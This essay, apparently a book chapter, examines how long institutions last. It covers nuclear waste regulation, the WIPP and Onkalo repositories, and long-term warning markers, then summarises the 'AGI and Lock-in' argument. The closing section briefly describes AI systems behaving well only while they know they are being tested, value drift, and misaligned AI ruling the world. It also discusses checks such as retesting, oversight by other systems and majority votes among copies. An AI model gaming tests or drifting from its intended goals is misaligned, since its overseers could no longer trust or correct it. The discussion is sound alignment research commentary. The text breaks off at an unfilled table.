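None of these institutions has kept a dangerous technology out of use worldwide. The papacy probably came closest to trying. In 1139, a church council under Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, but European armies went on using them for centuries. The Church's index of forbidden books, kept from 1559 to 1966, made some books harder to get in Catholic countries but could not stop printers elsewhere. In Japan, the shoguns, not the emperors, carried out the suppression of guns mentioned earlier. It covered a single country,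 and the last line of shoguns governed for about 265 years.

Several of these institutions may have lasted partly because they threatened few people. Japan's emperors rarely governed, so ambitious men could take power without removing them. Törbel's grazing rules gave no foreign government a reason to attack the village. An institution that enforced a worldwide ban would have to stop powerful governments and companies from doing what they wanted, and some of them would probably try to weaken or abolish it. The age of the papacy or the imperial house is therefore poor evidence that such an institution could last.

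## Nuclear waste: how regulators plan for institutions to fail

Nuclear waste has forced governments to do something they rarely have to do, which is write down how long they expect their own institutions to last. Some of the waste stays dangerous for much longer than any state has existed, so before regulators can license a disposal site, they have to decide for how long the safety calculations can assume that someone is looking after it. The usual limit is between 100 and 500 years.

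The physicist Alvin Weinberg raised the problem in "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", a lecture he gave in 1971 and published in *Science* the next year. Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, strongly supported nuclear power but called it a "Faustian bargain". In return for an almost inexhaustible source of energy, society would have to provide "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it was not used to. He repeated the passage in a sequel, which appeared in Japanese as *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996).

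Weinberg expected reactors to need most of this vigilance. Waste buried in salt would need much less, perhaps only enough to stop people drilling into it. He compared the commitment to the one people made when they took up farming, which was to work the land every year for ever. In *Beyond the Technological Fix*, he suggested confining nuclear energy to a few large sites as a first step towards permanent institutions for managing it.

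The comparison with farming is too optimistic. Farming has outlasted many states because farmers who stop working soon go hungry, whereas people who stop guarding nuclear waste save money, and the harm may fall on someone else centuries later.

### From guards to rock

At first, governments mostly stored dangerous waste and monitored it. At Hanford, in Washington State, the US government stored liquid waste from plutonium production in underground tanks. In 1973 one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons over several weeks. Staff recorded the falling level, but nobody acted on the readings.

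The US Atomic Energy Commission then proposed to keep waste from power reactors in surface buildings for up to a century while it looked for a permanent site. Critics feared that the temporary buildings would become permanent, and the government dropped the plan in 1975.

How long waste needs guarding depends on what it contains. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which cause much of the early danger, have half-lives of about 30 years, so only about a thousandth of them remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three-quarters of it remains after 10,000 years. People could plausibly guard the waste until most of the caesium and strontium had decayed, but not until most of the plutonium had.

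For long-lived waste, most countries therefore chose passive safety, which relies on rock and engineered barriers and needs no upkeep. They also considered it unfair for the people who used the electricity to leave later generations the work and cost of guarding the waste. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2011 safety requirements, operators must ensure safety by passive means as far as possible and minimise the need for action after a site is closed.

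Passive safety can still fail because of what people did at a site before the repository was built. The Atomic Energy Commission's first choice for a deep repository was a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, but the commission gave up the site in the early 1970s, partly because nobody could be sure of finding and plugging the old oil and gas wells in the area.

### What the rules assume

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the main American standard, known as 40 CFR 191, in 1985. It limits how much radioactive material may escape from a repository over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limits must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding them tenfold below 1 in 1,000.

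The EPA added six requirements because it did not fully trust such calculations. In the Federal Register, it called the requirements "equally important" and said they were meant to give adequate confidence that a site would stay within the limits. They include using several kinds of barrier, avoiding places with valuable minerals and keeping most of the waste retrievable for a reasonable time.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* calls for active institutional control, meaning people guarding, monitoring or maintaining the site, for as long as practicable. But the safety calculations can't include any protection from these controls after 100 years. A later section, *Active institutional controls*, applies the same limit to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico for plutonium-contaminated waste from making nuclear weapons.

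France allows longer periods. Its operators plan to monitor surface sites for short-lived waste for up to 300 years, and its guidance for deep repositories assumes that people could forget the site after 500 years. In Finland, safety studies can assume that land-use restrictions keep people from disturbing a repository for 200 years.

Regulators set these limits by convention, not from data on how long institutions last. At the 0.5% yearly hazard of premodern states, an institution would have a 61% chance of lasting 100 years, 22% of lasting 300 and 8% of lasting 500. By that standard, even 100 years of full credit is generous. But a new government could take over guarding a site from an old one, and people can remember the site long after the state that built it has gone.

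### Sixteen experts on the next 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 655 metres down in a bed of salt, in a region where companies drill for oil and gas and mine potash. Early calculations suggested that no radioactive material would escape for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed the site. The main danger was that someone would drill into it by accident after people had forgotten what was there.

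*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes an attempt to estimate how likely such an intrusion was. The organisers asked 71 people for names and received 126 nominations. Three professors then chose sixteen experts and put them in four teams. The members of one team described themselves as an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a physical scientist turned social scientist, and a geographer. The teams visited the site and spent about two months imagining possible futures. They then returned, and specialists questioned them about probabilities.

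| Team | Futures it considered | Chance that control or knowledge lasts | Chance of intrusion within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Different levels of technology, population and resource prices | 5–31% that precise knowledge of the site survives in the far future | 4% by oil or gas drilling; 49% that people deliberately reopen it to store more waste |
| Southwest | Technology grows, declines, or is lost and regained | 0.1% that the United States controls the site throughout | 8% |
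| Washington A | Resource use continues to grow, soars, stabilises, or is disrupted by war or political change | Close to zero after 200 years, according to three of its four members | About 40% for the same three members |
| Washington B | Different levels of wealth, government control, climate and prices | 80% for effective control in the first 200 years, 33% afterwards | 1% by oil or gas drilling; 3% by archaeologists or scientists |

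In one of the political futures, New Mexico leaves the United States to join Mexico; in another, northern Mexico and the American Southwest form a "Free State of Chihuahua". In the confusion, people might remember the site only as a story about buried treasure.

The Southwest team's figure of 0.1% for American control sounds pessimistic, but it implies a hazard of only about 0.07% a year, or a mean lifespan of roughly 1,450 years. That is far better than the record of premodern states. Three of Washington A's members went the other way. If current trends continued, they expected the chance of active control to halve every 25 years, a hazard of about 2.8% a year. (Control of one site can lapse while the state survives, so their figure isn't necessarily too high.)

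The fourth member of that team thought people could keep control for up to 2,000 years, though human rights might suffer as a result. He put the chance of intrusion at 7%, but his answers implied a 70% chance if there were no active controls.

About three-quarters of the total risk the Southwest team estimated came from futures in which technology is lost and later regained. If technology kept improving, people would probably be able to detect the waste, and if it collapsed for good, they couldn't drill that deep. But if it collapsed and then recovered, people might regain the ability to drill before they relearned what was buried there. Other dangerous technologies could pose a similar risk if people rediscovered them before rebuilding the institutions that had controlled them.

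The estimates deserve little weight. Three members of the Boston team gave rates for waste-injection wells without explaining their reasons, and those rates imply chances of hitting WIPP's waste of 1%, 29% and 82%. Hora and colleagues call the results speculative and suggest that the list of ways people might intrude may be worth more than the numbers. The executive summary gives the chance of intrusion in two teams' work as 1% to 7%, but these figures seem to describe individual futures, and the totals are higher.

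When the EPA wrote detailed rules for WIPP in 1996, it told the Department of Energy to assume that drilling in the region would continue at its average rate over the previous century, rather than rely on imagined futures. By 2019, an oil and gas boom had roughly doubled that rate.

### Two reports from the National Academies

In 1992 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on a standard for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury spent fuel from power reactors. Its questions included whether active controls could be expected to prevent people from breaching the repository, and whether scientists could predict the probability of a breach over 10,000 years.

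The committee answered no to both questions in its 1995 report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*. It thought some institutions would probably continue, but found no basis in experience for relying on them beyond a few centuries. It also saw no scientific way to estimate the probability of intrusion, which depends on what future people will know, want and be able to do. The committee recommended assuming that someone drills a single hole through a waste canister and calculating the resulting harm. This tests how well the repository would withstand an intrusion without estimating how likely one is.

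The committee also saw no scientific reason to stop the calculation at 10,000 years, because the highest radiation doses could come later. It judged the geology stable enough to assess for about a million years. The EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years in its 2001 Yucca Mountain rule (40 CFR 197). A federal court struck down that period in 2004 because it did not follow the Academy's advice.

Since 2008, the rule has limited the yearly dose to a person living nearby to 0.15 millisieverts for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert after that, up to a million years. People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. For intrusion, the rule follows the committee in assuming a single borehole. It assumes the drilling happens at the earliest time when a canister would be so decayed that drillers might not notice hitting it, so the date depends on corrosion and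 not on how long any government lasts.

The Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010, less than two years after the EPA adopted the million-year standard. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

The Academies' second report, *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), covered sites contaminated by the nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy expected that 109 of its 144 sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It planned to leave contamination in place at those sites and rely on barriers, fences and legal restrictions on the land.

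The committee told planners to assume that many of these measures would eventually fail. Monitoring competes for money every year with more visible work, and staff grow careless when nothing happens for a long time. New landowners may not know about a restriction or may have reasons to ignore it. The committee also distrusted barriers near the surface, because scientists could be wrong about how contaminants move. It preferred removing contamination where possible. Elsewhere, it wanted several layers of protection and regular reviews conducted on the assumption that earlier decisions might have been mistaken.

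### When controls failed early

The history of Maxey Flats, a burial ground for low-level waste in Kentucky, supports the committee's pessimism. A private company opened it in 1963 under a state licence, and the owners expected the dense soil to hold the waste almost indefinitely. But rainwater collected in the trenches, and within about ten years investigators found plutonium outside them. The site stopped taking waste in 1977. Records of what lay in each trench were incomplete, and some had been lost, which made it harder to work out what was leaking. Kentucky had charged a fee to pay for perpetual care, but the money covered only a small part of the eventual cost.

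In Goiânia, Brazil, a radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building in 1985 and left a caesium source behind. Two scavengers took the source in 1987 and sold it for scrap. It contaminated about 250 people and killed four.

The governments of Kentucky and Brazil each failed at a particular job without a war, a revolution or the end of the state. We can't estimate a failure rate from these cases, because well-run sites attract much less attention, but they show that counting on even 100 years of competent control can be optimistic.

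### Onkalo

Finland is the furthest ahead with deep disposal and is the only country to have licensed a repository for spent fuel to operate. Its government set a timetable in 1983, parliament approved a site at Olkiluoto, on the west coast, in 2001, and construction began in 2004. On 22 October 2026, the government gave the waste company Posiva an operating licence for the repository, called Onkalo (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026).

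Onkalo has several barriers between the fuel and the surface:

- Spent fuel goes into copper canisters with cast-iron inserts for strength. Copper corrodes very slowly in groundwater that contains no oxygen.
- Each canister sits in a hole packed with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and slows the movement of water.
- Workers will fill the tunnels and shafts and seal them.
- More than 400 metres of rock, about 1.9 billion years old, separates the canisters from people and from weather.

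The design is meant to isolate the fuel for at least 100,000 years. Some chemists at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have argued that copper could corrode faster than expected. In 2018 a Swedish court advised against approving a repository of the same type until the developer resolved these doubts, but the Swedish government approved it in 2022. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, concluded in August 2026 that Onkalo meets its safety requirements. With passive safety, regulators don't have to predict what institutions will do, but they still have to predict how metal, clay and water will behave over very long periods.

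Disposal has not begun. Posiva started drilling the first hole for an actual canister, 8.4 metres deep, on 26 August 2026, according to Dalton's *Drilling Begins For First Final Disposal Hole At Onkalo Repository in Finland* (2026). Posiva still has to finish tests, and STUK has to inspect the plant before disposal can start. On 30 November, Joule Post still expected the first disposal in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has not announced a date.

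The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, then fill and close the repository. The Finnish state will take over responsibility for the fuel and receive the essential records.

Onkalo will need working institutions for about a century, nearly as long as Finland has been independent, before it can do without them. If they fail halfway through, some of the fuel will still be on the surface and the tunnels will be open. Posiva applied for a licence only until the end of 2070, so later governments will have to agree to continue. It also has to update its long-term safety case within ten years. Posiva's chief executive named the stability of Finnish society as one of the conditions that made the licence possible.

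Finland has prepared for this century better than Kentucky did. Reactor owners pay into a state fund while their plants are earning money, so future governments won't have to pay the whole cost. Lasting a century is also much easier than lasting 10,000 years, and if the Finnish state ended sooner, a successor would have a strong reason to finish the work.

### Sealing the waste or looking after it

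Some critics of deep disposal think it is a mistake to put waste out of reach. They prefer "rolling stewardship", in which each generation keeps the waste where people can monitor it, repairs or replaces the containers, and passes the knowledge and money to the next. Gordon Edwards of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, one of its best-known advocates, argues that nobody can prove a sealed repository will work, and that people who have abandoned the waste won't be able to fix it if it leaks.

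Critics of deep disposal can point to Asse, a former salt mine in Germany where workers put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste between 1967 and 1978. Water has been seeping in since at least 1988, and a 2013 law requires the operator to remove the waste if it can do so safely. The work will take decades and cost billions of euros. Defenders reply that Asse was a poor site, already hollowed out by mining, and that no careful regulator would license it now.

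A bigger problem for rolling stewardship over long periods is the number of handovers. If a generation lasts 25 years, 10,000 years requires 400 of them. Even if each had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 2%. To raise that to 90%, each handover's chance of failure would have to be below 3 in 10,000. Over 300 years there are only 12 handovers, so a 99% success rate for each gives an 89% chance of completing them all.

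One missed handover in the stewardship of nuclear waste needn't be a disaster, because storage casks can survive some years of neglect and a later government could take them over. But spent fuel on the surface is easier to attack or steal than fuel deep underground, and the danger is greatest during wars and upheavals, when guards are most likely to leave.

Many countries combine the two approaches. France requires its planned deep repository to stay reversible for at least 100 years, so that later generations can change the design or remove waste. They have this choice while institutions are likely to exist, and the rock can contain the waste afterwards. But later governments could also keep postponing closure, which would turn the site into the kind of long-term storage it was meant to replace.

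Experts have also become less willing to let a closed repository be forgotten. *Markers and Deep Geological Repositories* (Pescatore and Schröder, 2014) describes an international project whose members expect some oversight to continue after closure, perhaps for a few centuries. They want local communities to help preserve the memory of a site, alongside passive institutional controls such as markers and archives. A repository with passive safety should remain safe even if this effort fails, so the oversight is only a backup.

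### Dangers that people can make again

Nuclear waste is an unusually easy case for passive safety. It is a known quantity of material in a known place, it becomes less radioactive every year, and few people want it. If a repository did leak, the harm would probably be local. Regulators also mainly consider accidental intrusion, and they generally hold people who knowingly dig up waste responsible for the results.

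The main danger from weapons and engineered pathogens is deliberate use, and destroying existing stocks doesn't remove it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus, and governments could agree to destroy both collections. But in 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a closely related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by post. Someone with similar skills could probably recreate smallpox, so destroying the collections would not end the need for policing. Deep disposal doesn't stop countries with reactors from producing more nuclear waste, either.

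Even the technical defences against pandemics mentioned earlier need people to maintain them. Under a rule like the EPA's, regulators of engineered pathogens could not count on guards and inspectors after 100 years, and they would have no physical barrier comparable to 400 metres of rock to rely on instead.

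## Nuclear waste: passing a warning on for ten thousand years

A sealed repository can do without guards, but people who have forgotten about it could still drill into it. For more than forty years, governments have paid experts to find ways to make a warning last, usually for 10,000 years. Nobody knows what language people will speak by then, who will govern them or what machines they will have. The warning also must not make them curious enough to dig.

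The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, reviewed the history of these attempts in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019). The NEA would rather keep people informed than frighten them away, as many early proposals tried to do.

### The atomic priesthood

The US Department of Energy set up the Human Interference Task Force in 1980 or 1981 (accounts differ) to reduce the chance that people would disturb a repository. According to Mraz (2018), in *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, the task force suggested, among other things, surrounding a site with obelisks about seven metres high, carrying messages at several levels of detail.

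The engineering company Bechtel hired Thomas Sebeok, an expert on signs and symbols, to advise the task force, as Sebeok (1982) recalls in *Pandora's Box*. He proposed an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, radiation doctors, linguists and other scholars, who would choose their own successors and keep the truth about the waste to themselves. Everyone else would get a "false trail", a legend retold in a yearly ritual to make them avoid the site out of superstition.

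The task force seems to have left this idea out of its final report. A priesthood would be undemocratic, and the priests could use their secret for their own ends. It would also have to last about five times as long as the papacy has. If its risk of ending each year were the same as a Benedictine abbey's, about 0.18%, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 65 million.

Sebeok's less famous advice, in *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, was better. He recommended a relay in which people would keep rewriting the message for their successors, with each plan looking no more than three generations ahead. He also wanted many copies, and a mixture of pictures, words, and signs physically linked to the danger, so that the message wouldn't depend on one kind of sign.

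A German journal put the same problem to about a dozen scholars in the early 1980s. Two of them, Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri, suggested breeding cats that change colour near radiation, and using songs and stories to teach people to leave when that happens. Nobody has bred the cats, but the idea has inspired a documentary, a song and T-shirts, and more people have probably learned about nuclear waste from it than from most official reports.

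### Thorns, faces and monoliths

In 1993, Sandia National Laboratories published the work of two teams of experts on markers for WIPP, the repository in New Mexico. They built on the futures that the earlier panel of sixteen had imagined. Their messages had four levels:

1. People made this place.
2. It is dangerous.
3. What is buried here, why, when and by whom.
4. Detailed maps, diagrams and technical records.

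Someone who could understand only the first two levels might still stop digging, and someone who understood more could look for the rest.

One team designed a panel showing a horrified face and a nauseated one beside a text in several languages. They left space on it for later readers to add a translation into their own language. The other team told the story in a sequence of pictures, which works only if people read them in the right order. Mraz also points out that the people in the drawings are all white men.

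The best-known design is the Landscape of Thorns, a field of giant stone spikes sticking out at odd angles. The spikes were meant to accompany the message "This place is not a place of honor" and to convey danger without words to people of any culture. They might seem threatening, but they could also attract tourists.

The teams wanted materials that nobody would bother to recycle. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the task force had already advised against precious metals and valuable stones because looters had robbed burial sites.

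The Sandia experts expected markers to become less effective over time, at a rate that depended on who was intruding, for what purpose and with what technology. They called for more research before anyone built a system meant to last 10,000 years. The Department of Energy was more confident and wanted WIPP's safety calculations to assume that markers and records would prevent about 99% of accidental drilling for several centuries after the guards left. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected this assumption when it certified the site in 1998.

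A 2004 plan called for 32 monoliths around WIPP, each seven metres high, and 16 more around an information centre in the middle. Officials later began to reconsider it. Some people working on WIPP argued that huge monuments would be out of proportion to the risk.

### Many channels instead of one monument

From 2011 to 2018, the NEA ran an international project on how to preserve the memory of repositories. Its members came from 14 countries and included archivists, regulators and waste companies. The project dropped the aim of scaring people, partly because later generations might have good reasons to open a repository. It described 35 methods and recommended combining several, so that the message would survive if one of them failed.

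The project also studied recent losses of information about 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, none of them nuclear. Poor records, small budgets and staff departures contributed much more to these losses than decaying documents did. People rarely forgot a site altogether, and they tended to lose the details of its contents first, according to NEA's *Articles about strategic aspects of the preservation of Records, Knowledge & Memory* (2014). The researchers chose these sites because information had been lost, so the sample can't show how often that happens.

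**Archives** would hold the technical records. The Vatican's archive is more than 1,000 years old, but the NEA found few well-kept archives older than 500 years. It therefore recommends keeping copies in local, national and international archives, and choosing a "set of essential records" from the many thousands that a repository produces. France prints some of its records on paper that should last 600 to 1,000 years. It has also developed a sapphire disc that could survive for a million years, although a hammer could break it.

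**The Key Information File** would be a summary of about 40 pages for readers with no special training. It would explain where the repository is, what it contains, why people built it and where to find the detailed records. Town halls, libraries and websites would have copies. If the archives disappeared, the file should still contain enough to stop someone drilling into the repository by accident. Later generations would update it as language changed.

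**Local heritage** would keep people interested enough to look for the documents. In Dessel, Belgium, the waste agency and local residents created a visitor centre near a planned disposal site. Belgium also has a local fund that is supposed to pay for community projects for as long as the waste is dangerous. In the Netherlands, a storage building for high-level waste is due to fade from orange to white between 2003 and 2103 to imitate radioactive decay. Even a garbled local story might lead someone to an archive.

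**International mechanisms** are a backup in case a state collapses or its borders change. Foreign databases and catalogues could record the site, and inspectors who check that nobody diverts plutonium to weapons would keep watching it. These inspections would last only as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and much of the information would be secret. If a war cut off international cooperation, local copies of the records should remain.

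Markers and time capsules are a backup in case all these links break. Osaka Castle has two identical time capsules, buried in 1970. One was opened in 2000 and is supposed to be reopened every century, while the other is to stay closed for 5,000 years.

The last safeguard is the rock around the waste. In all 12 countries whose rules the NEA compared, a repository has to meet its safety limits even if people forget it. *Long-term marking or: science is more important than fiction*, from the Swiss waste organisation Nagra, accepts that people may forget. Swiss law requires a permanent marker, so Nagra must submit a plan for one by about 2030, but it expects the waste to stay sealed whether or not anyone remembers it.

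### Copies need people to replace them

Having many channels helps much less if nobody maintains them. Suppose there are 35 independent copies of a warning, each with the same chance of being lost every year and a mean life of 500 years. The last copy would disappear after about 2,000 years on average, and the chance that any lasted 10,000 years would be about 1 in 14 million.

Now suppose there are only five copies, but people replace each lost copy by duplicating a surviving one, which takes 50 years on average. The chance of having at least one copy throughout 10,000 years would be about 99%. One war could destroy several copies at once, so the real chance would be lower. Still, the example shows why Sebeok's relay is more promising than a monument. Similarly, people rebuild Ise, a Shinto shrine in Japan, every 20 years or so, which preserves both its design and the skills needed to build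 it.

Relaying a warning from generation to generation only works if each one wants to pass it on, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA's) experts are still working out how to encourage that. The NEA's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) describes a workshop in Dessel in November 2022, attended by about 85 experts from 16 countries. The workshop ended with group discussions of why to preserve awareness of the waste, what to preserve, and who should do it. The NEA's project had started with much the same questions in 2011.

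Cornelius Holtorf, an archaeologist who works with the NEA, thinks planners should practise questioning their assumptions about the future. He compares this to archaeologists trying to imagine past societies very different from their own (Holtorf 2025, *All timescales on the agenda*). In June 2026, he ran a workshop for about 20 members of the NEA's expert group, using the Key Information File as the example. In one participant's opinion, a file written today would be "entirely meaningless" by the time a repository closed, at least a century from now, but people would learn from writing it (Holtorf 2026, *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste*). A century is 1% of the period the warning is meant to cover.

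### How long messages have lasted

The most encouraging evidence comes from Australia. In 2016, the geographer Patrick Nunn and the linguist Nicholas Reid collected Aboriginal stories about the sea covering land where people used to live or hunt, from 21 places around the coast. For each place, they worked out how much lower the sea must have been for the story to be true, and compared this with the geological record of sea level. They concluded that the stories were between about 7,000 and 13,000 years old.

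The dates for the rising sea are fairly secure, but its link to the stories is weaker. Europeans wrote the stories down only in the past 250 years or so. People could have invented some of them to explain islands or shallow water, and flood stories are common around the world. In one story, Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne, was once a hunting ground. Sediments suggest that much of the bay may have dried out again and stayed dry until about 1,000 years ago, so that story could be far younger than Nunn and Reid estimated.

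Twenty-one such stories are harder to explain away than one, so I would not dismiss the idea that some are 7,000 years old.

 […]

Even so, nobody knows how many equally old stories have disappeared. Aboriginal groups also lived in the same places for thousands of years and had relatives check that a storyteller got the details right, whereas the people living near a repository may do neither.

Japan's tsunami stones test whether warnings change what people do. A stone in the village of Aneyoshi, carved after a tsunami in 1933, bears a warning not to build below it. People obeyed, and the village escaped the tsunamis of 1960 and 2011. The stone's date is certain, but its warning had to last only 78 years. The NEA found that people in many other places ignored their stones or didn't know about them. The stones seemed to work where schools and ceremonies reminded people of past tsunamis, though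 this finding rests largely on media reports. The NEA says that some stones are thousands of years old, but press accounts from 2011 put the oldest at about 600 years.

Ancient tombs are a more discouraging case. Thieves robbed nearly all the royal tombs in Egypt's Valley of the Kings in antiquity. Court records from around 1100 BC contain confessions by tomb robbers, who shared the language and religion of the people who buried the kings. Officials beat the suspects, so some details may be false, but the empty tombs support the general story. The coffin of King Tabnit of Sidon, in modern Lebanon, dates from about 500 BC. Its inscription curses anyone who opens it and says that there is no silver or gold inside. Excavators opened it in 1887, more than a century after scholars had learned to read Phoenician, the language of the curse.

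Writing can also become unreadable. The last dated inscription in Egyptian hieroglyphs is from AD 394, and people later lost the ability to read the script until the 1820s. The modern reading is secure because the Rosetta Stone has the same text in Greek and scholars have since checked their translations against thousands of other inscriptions. Linear A, a script used in Crete about 3,500 years ago, has no such parallel text and remains undeciphered. Experts disagree about whether the Indus script of South Asia even records a language. The Sandia teams' proposal to repeat a warning in several languages is therefore sensible.

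### The case for leaving a site unmarked

Some people think markers would do more harm than good. A large monument suggests that something valuable lies underneath, and a detailed one shows anyone who wants plutonium where to look. Tutankhamun's tomb supports this view. Robbers broke in soon after his burial, but then debris covered the entrance and people forgot where the tomb was, so most of its treasure was still there when archaeologists found it in 1922.

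Being forgotten protected the tomb partly because few people had another reason to dig there. At WIPP, companies are likely to drill for oil and gas whether or not they know about the waste. The NEA cites Hanford, where staff buried radioactive waste between 1945 and 1975 in a place they considered remote and left it unmarked to avoid drawing attention to it. Workers later found it while digging for something else.

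The case for a marker is strong at WIPP but weaker at a site like Onkalo, which is in ordinary bedrock. A modest marker that explains what is buried would probably attract fewer treasure hunters than a field of giant spikes, and would cost much less.

### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

In several of these cases, people had the information and ignored it. Egypt's tomb robbers knew what they were doing. After a tsunami destroyed Aneyoshi in 1896, people rebuilt the village in the same place and moved uphill only after a second disaster in 1933. The leaking tank at Hanford was another example.

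Sebeok's priesthood was meant to keep people away from the site with a legend, without most of them knowing the real reason. It would fail once they stopped believing the legend. The NEA tries to preserve both the information about the site and the will to act on it, and says its success can be judged only by whether each generation sees the point of the work and passes it on.

Future generations need unusually little motivation to stay safe from nuclear waste, because they only have to leave it alone. A ban on a weapon, by contrast, requires governments to keep paying inspectors and to give up something they might want. People in 10,000 years could learn from a message how deadly smallpox was, but the message couldn't make them inspect laboratories, and too much detail could help someone recreate the virus. AI systems might one day be able to both store a goal and act on it, which no archive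 or monument can do.

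## The argument that AI could make institutions last for millions of years

All the institutions discussed so far have depended on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. Some researchers think AI could remove this dependence. The fullest version of their argument is *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022 and Forethought released in 2023.

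They assume that people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It doesn't have to be much more intelligent than people. Someone could then build an AGI-based institution, in which AI systems do all the essential work and have the institution's rules as their goal. Finnveden and colleagues make three claims:

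1. People could store a detailed set of goals for a very long time without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, they could build an AGI-based institution that would very probably pursue those goals competently until something outside stopped it, or until the goals themselves required it to stop.
3. If countries with a large majority of the world's economic and military power jointly created such an institution and armed it against attack, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

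The result would be a form of lock-in, meaning an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes for an important feature of the world remain likely. (Human extinction would be another.)

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they don't claim that anyone will build it. Nobody has built one, so we have no lifespans to analyse, as we do for states and constitutions, and can only judge the argument by examining its steps.

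### Why the past might be a poor guide

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that change people's values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems don't age, so there would be no succession crises like those of medieval monarchies, and assassination would achieve little if the systems had copies in many places.

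New technologies have often changed what people believe. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would stop if people invented everything that can be invented. Even before then, a government with overwhelming power could probably survive them. Rebellion would also be less of a threat if loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and police, since many coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside.

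These are good reasons not to apply the hazard of premodern states directly to an AGI-based institution. But for a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, AI would have to cut that hazard by 99.8%, from 0.5% a year to 1 in 95,000. If it cut the hazard by only 99%, the chance would be 61%. Finnveden and colleagues say their four causes may not be the only ones, and AI could add others, such as software faults.

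They also point out that an institution's goals could conflict. Suppose an institution is meant to stay in power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these goals.

### Storing a goal

A written constitution leaves many questions unanswered. We can read the Bible, for example, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either digital emulations of human brains, if those turn out to be possible, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. Later generations could run a copy and ask it about cases the constitution doesn't cover.

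A stored mind is digital data, and computers can protect data by keeping several copies of each piece and correcting any that disagree with the majority. The chance that random damage affects most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an extremely long calculation is feasible.

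To guard against fires and earthquakes, the institution could keep copies in different places. Suppose there are five data centres, each of which is destroyed once a decade on average and takes a month to replace. If these losses are independent, the chance that all five will be lost at the same time during a million years is about 0.2%. Lost copies of a warning about nuclear waste could be replaced in the same way, but much more slowly.

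A world war could destroy all five copies at once, so the risk of losing every copy depends almost entirely on events that affect every site. Finnveden and colleagues agree that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out well-distributed copies. They call this part of the argument solid, which seems right. But people can ignore an archive, however well it survives, so something also has to act on the stored goal.

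### Making AI systems pursue the goal

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues said in 2022 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people.

They give several reasons to think this could change. Most people care about their own survival and status as well as their job, but developers might be able to design AI systems that care only about the job. Developers could also test an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies, including ones designed to tempt it to misbehave, which isn't possible with a human general. And they might learn to read its thoughts directly.

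An AI system that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, so tests are much more convincing if developers can also read the system's thoughts. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that an adequate solution is possible with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that anyone will find it in time. If nobody does, and companies keep building more capable systems anyway, AI systems with unintended goals could end up ruling the world in place of ordinary human politics.

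### Checking for drift

Even an AI system that starts with the right goal could undergo value drift, a gradual and unintended change in its goals. It has to learn to be useful, and learning could change its goals. A system that kept its goals entirely separate from its knowledge would avoid this problem, but AI systems may turn out to be more like humans, whose values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking.

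Finnveden and colleagues propose several checks:

- Systems whose jobs don't require a long memory can go back to an earlier, well-tested version as often as necessary.
- Systems that need long experience can work under less experienced ones, which stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- The institution can keep retesting every system as it learns.
- For important decisions, it can start up several copies of the original system, brief them in different ways, and let them discuss the question and vote.

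Voting is very effective if the copies make mistakes independently. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong decision. The table shows how often the majority is wrong, first with independent errors only, and then with an added 1% chance that every copy makes the same mistake.

| Copies voting | Independent errors only | With a 1% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
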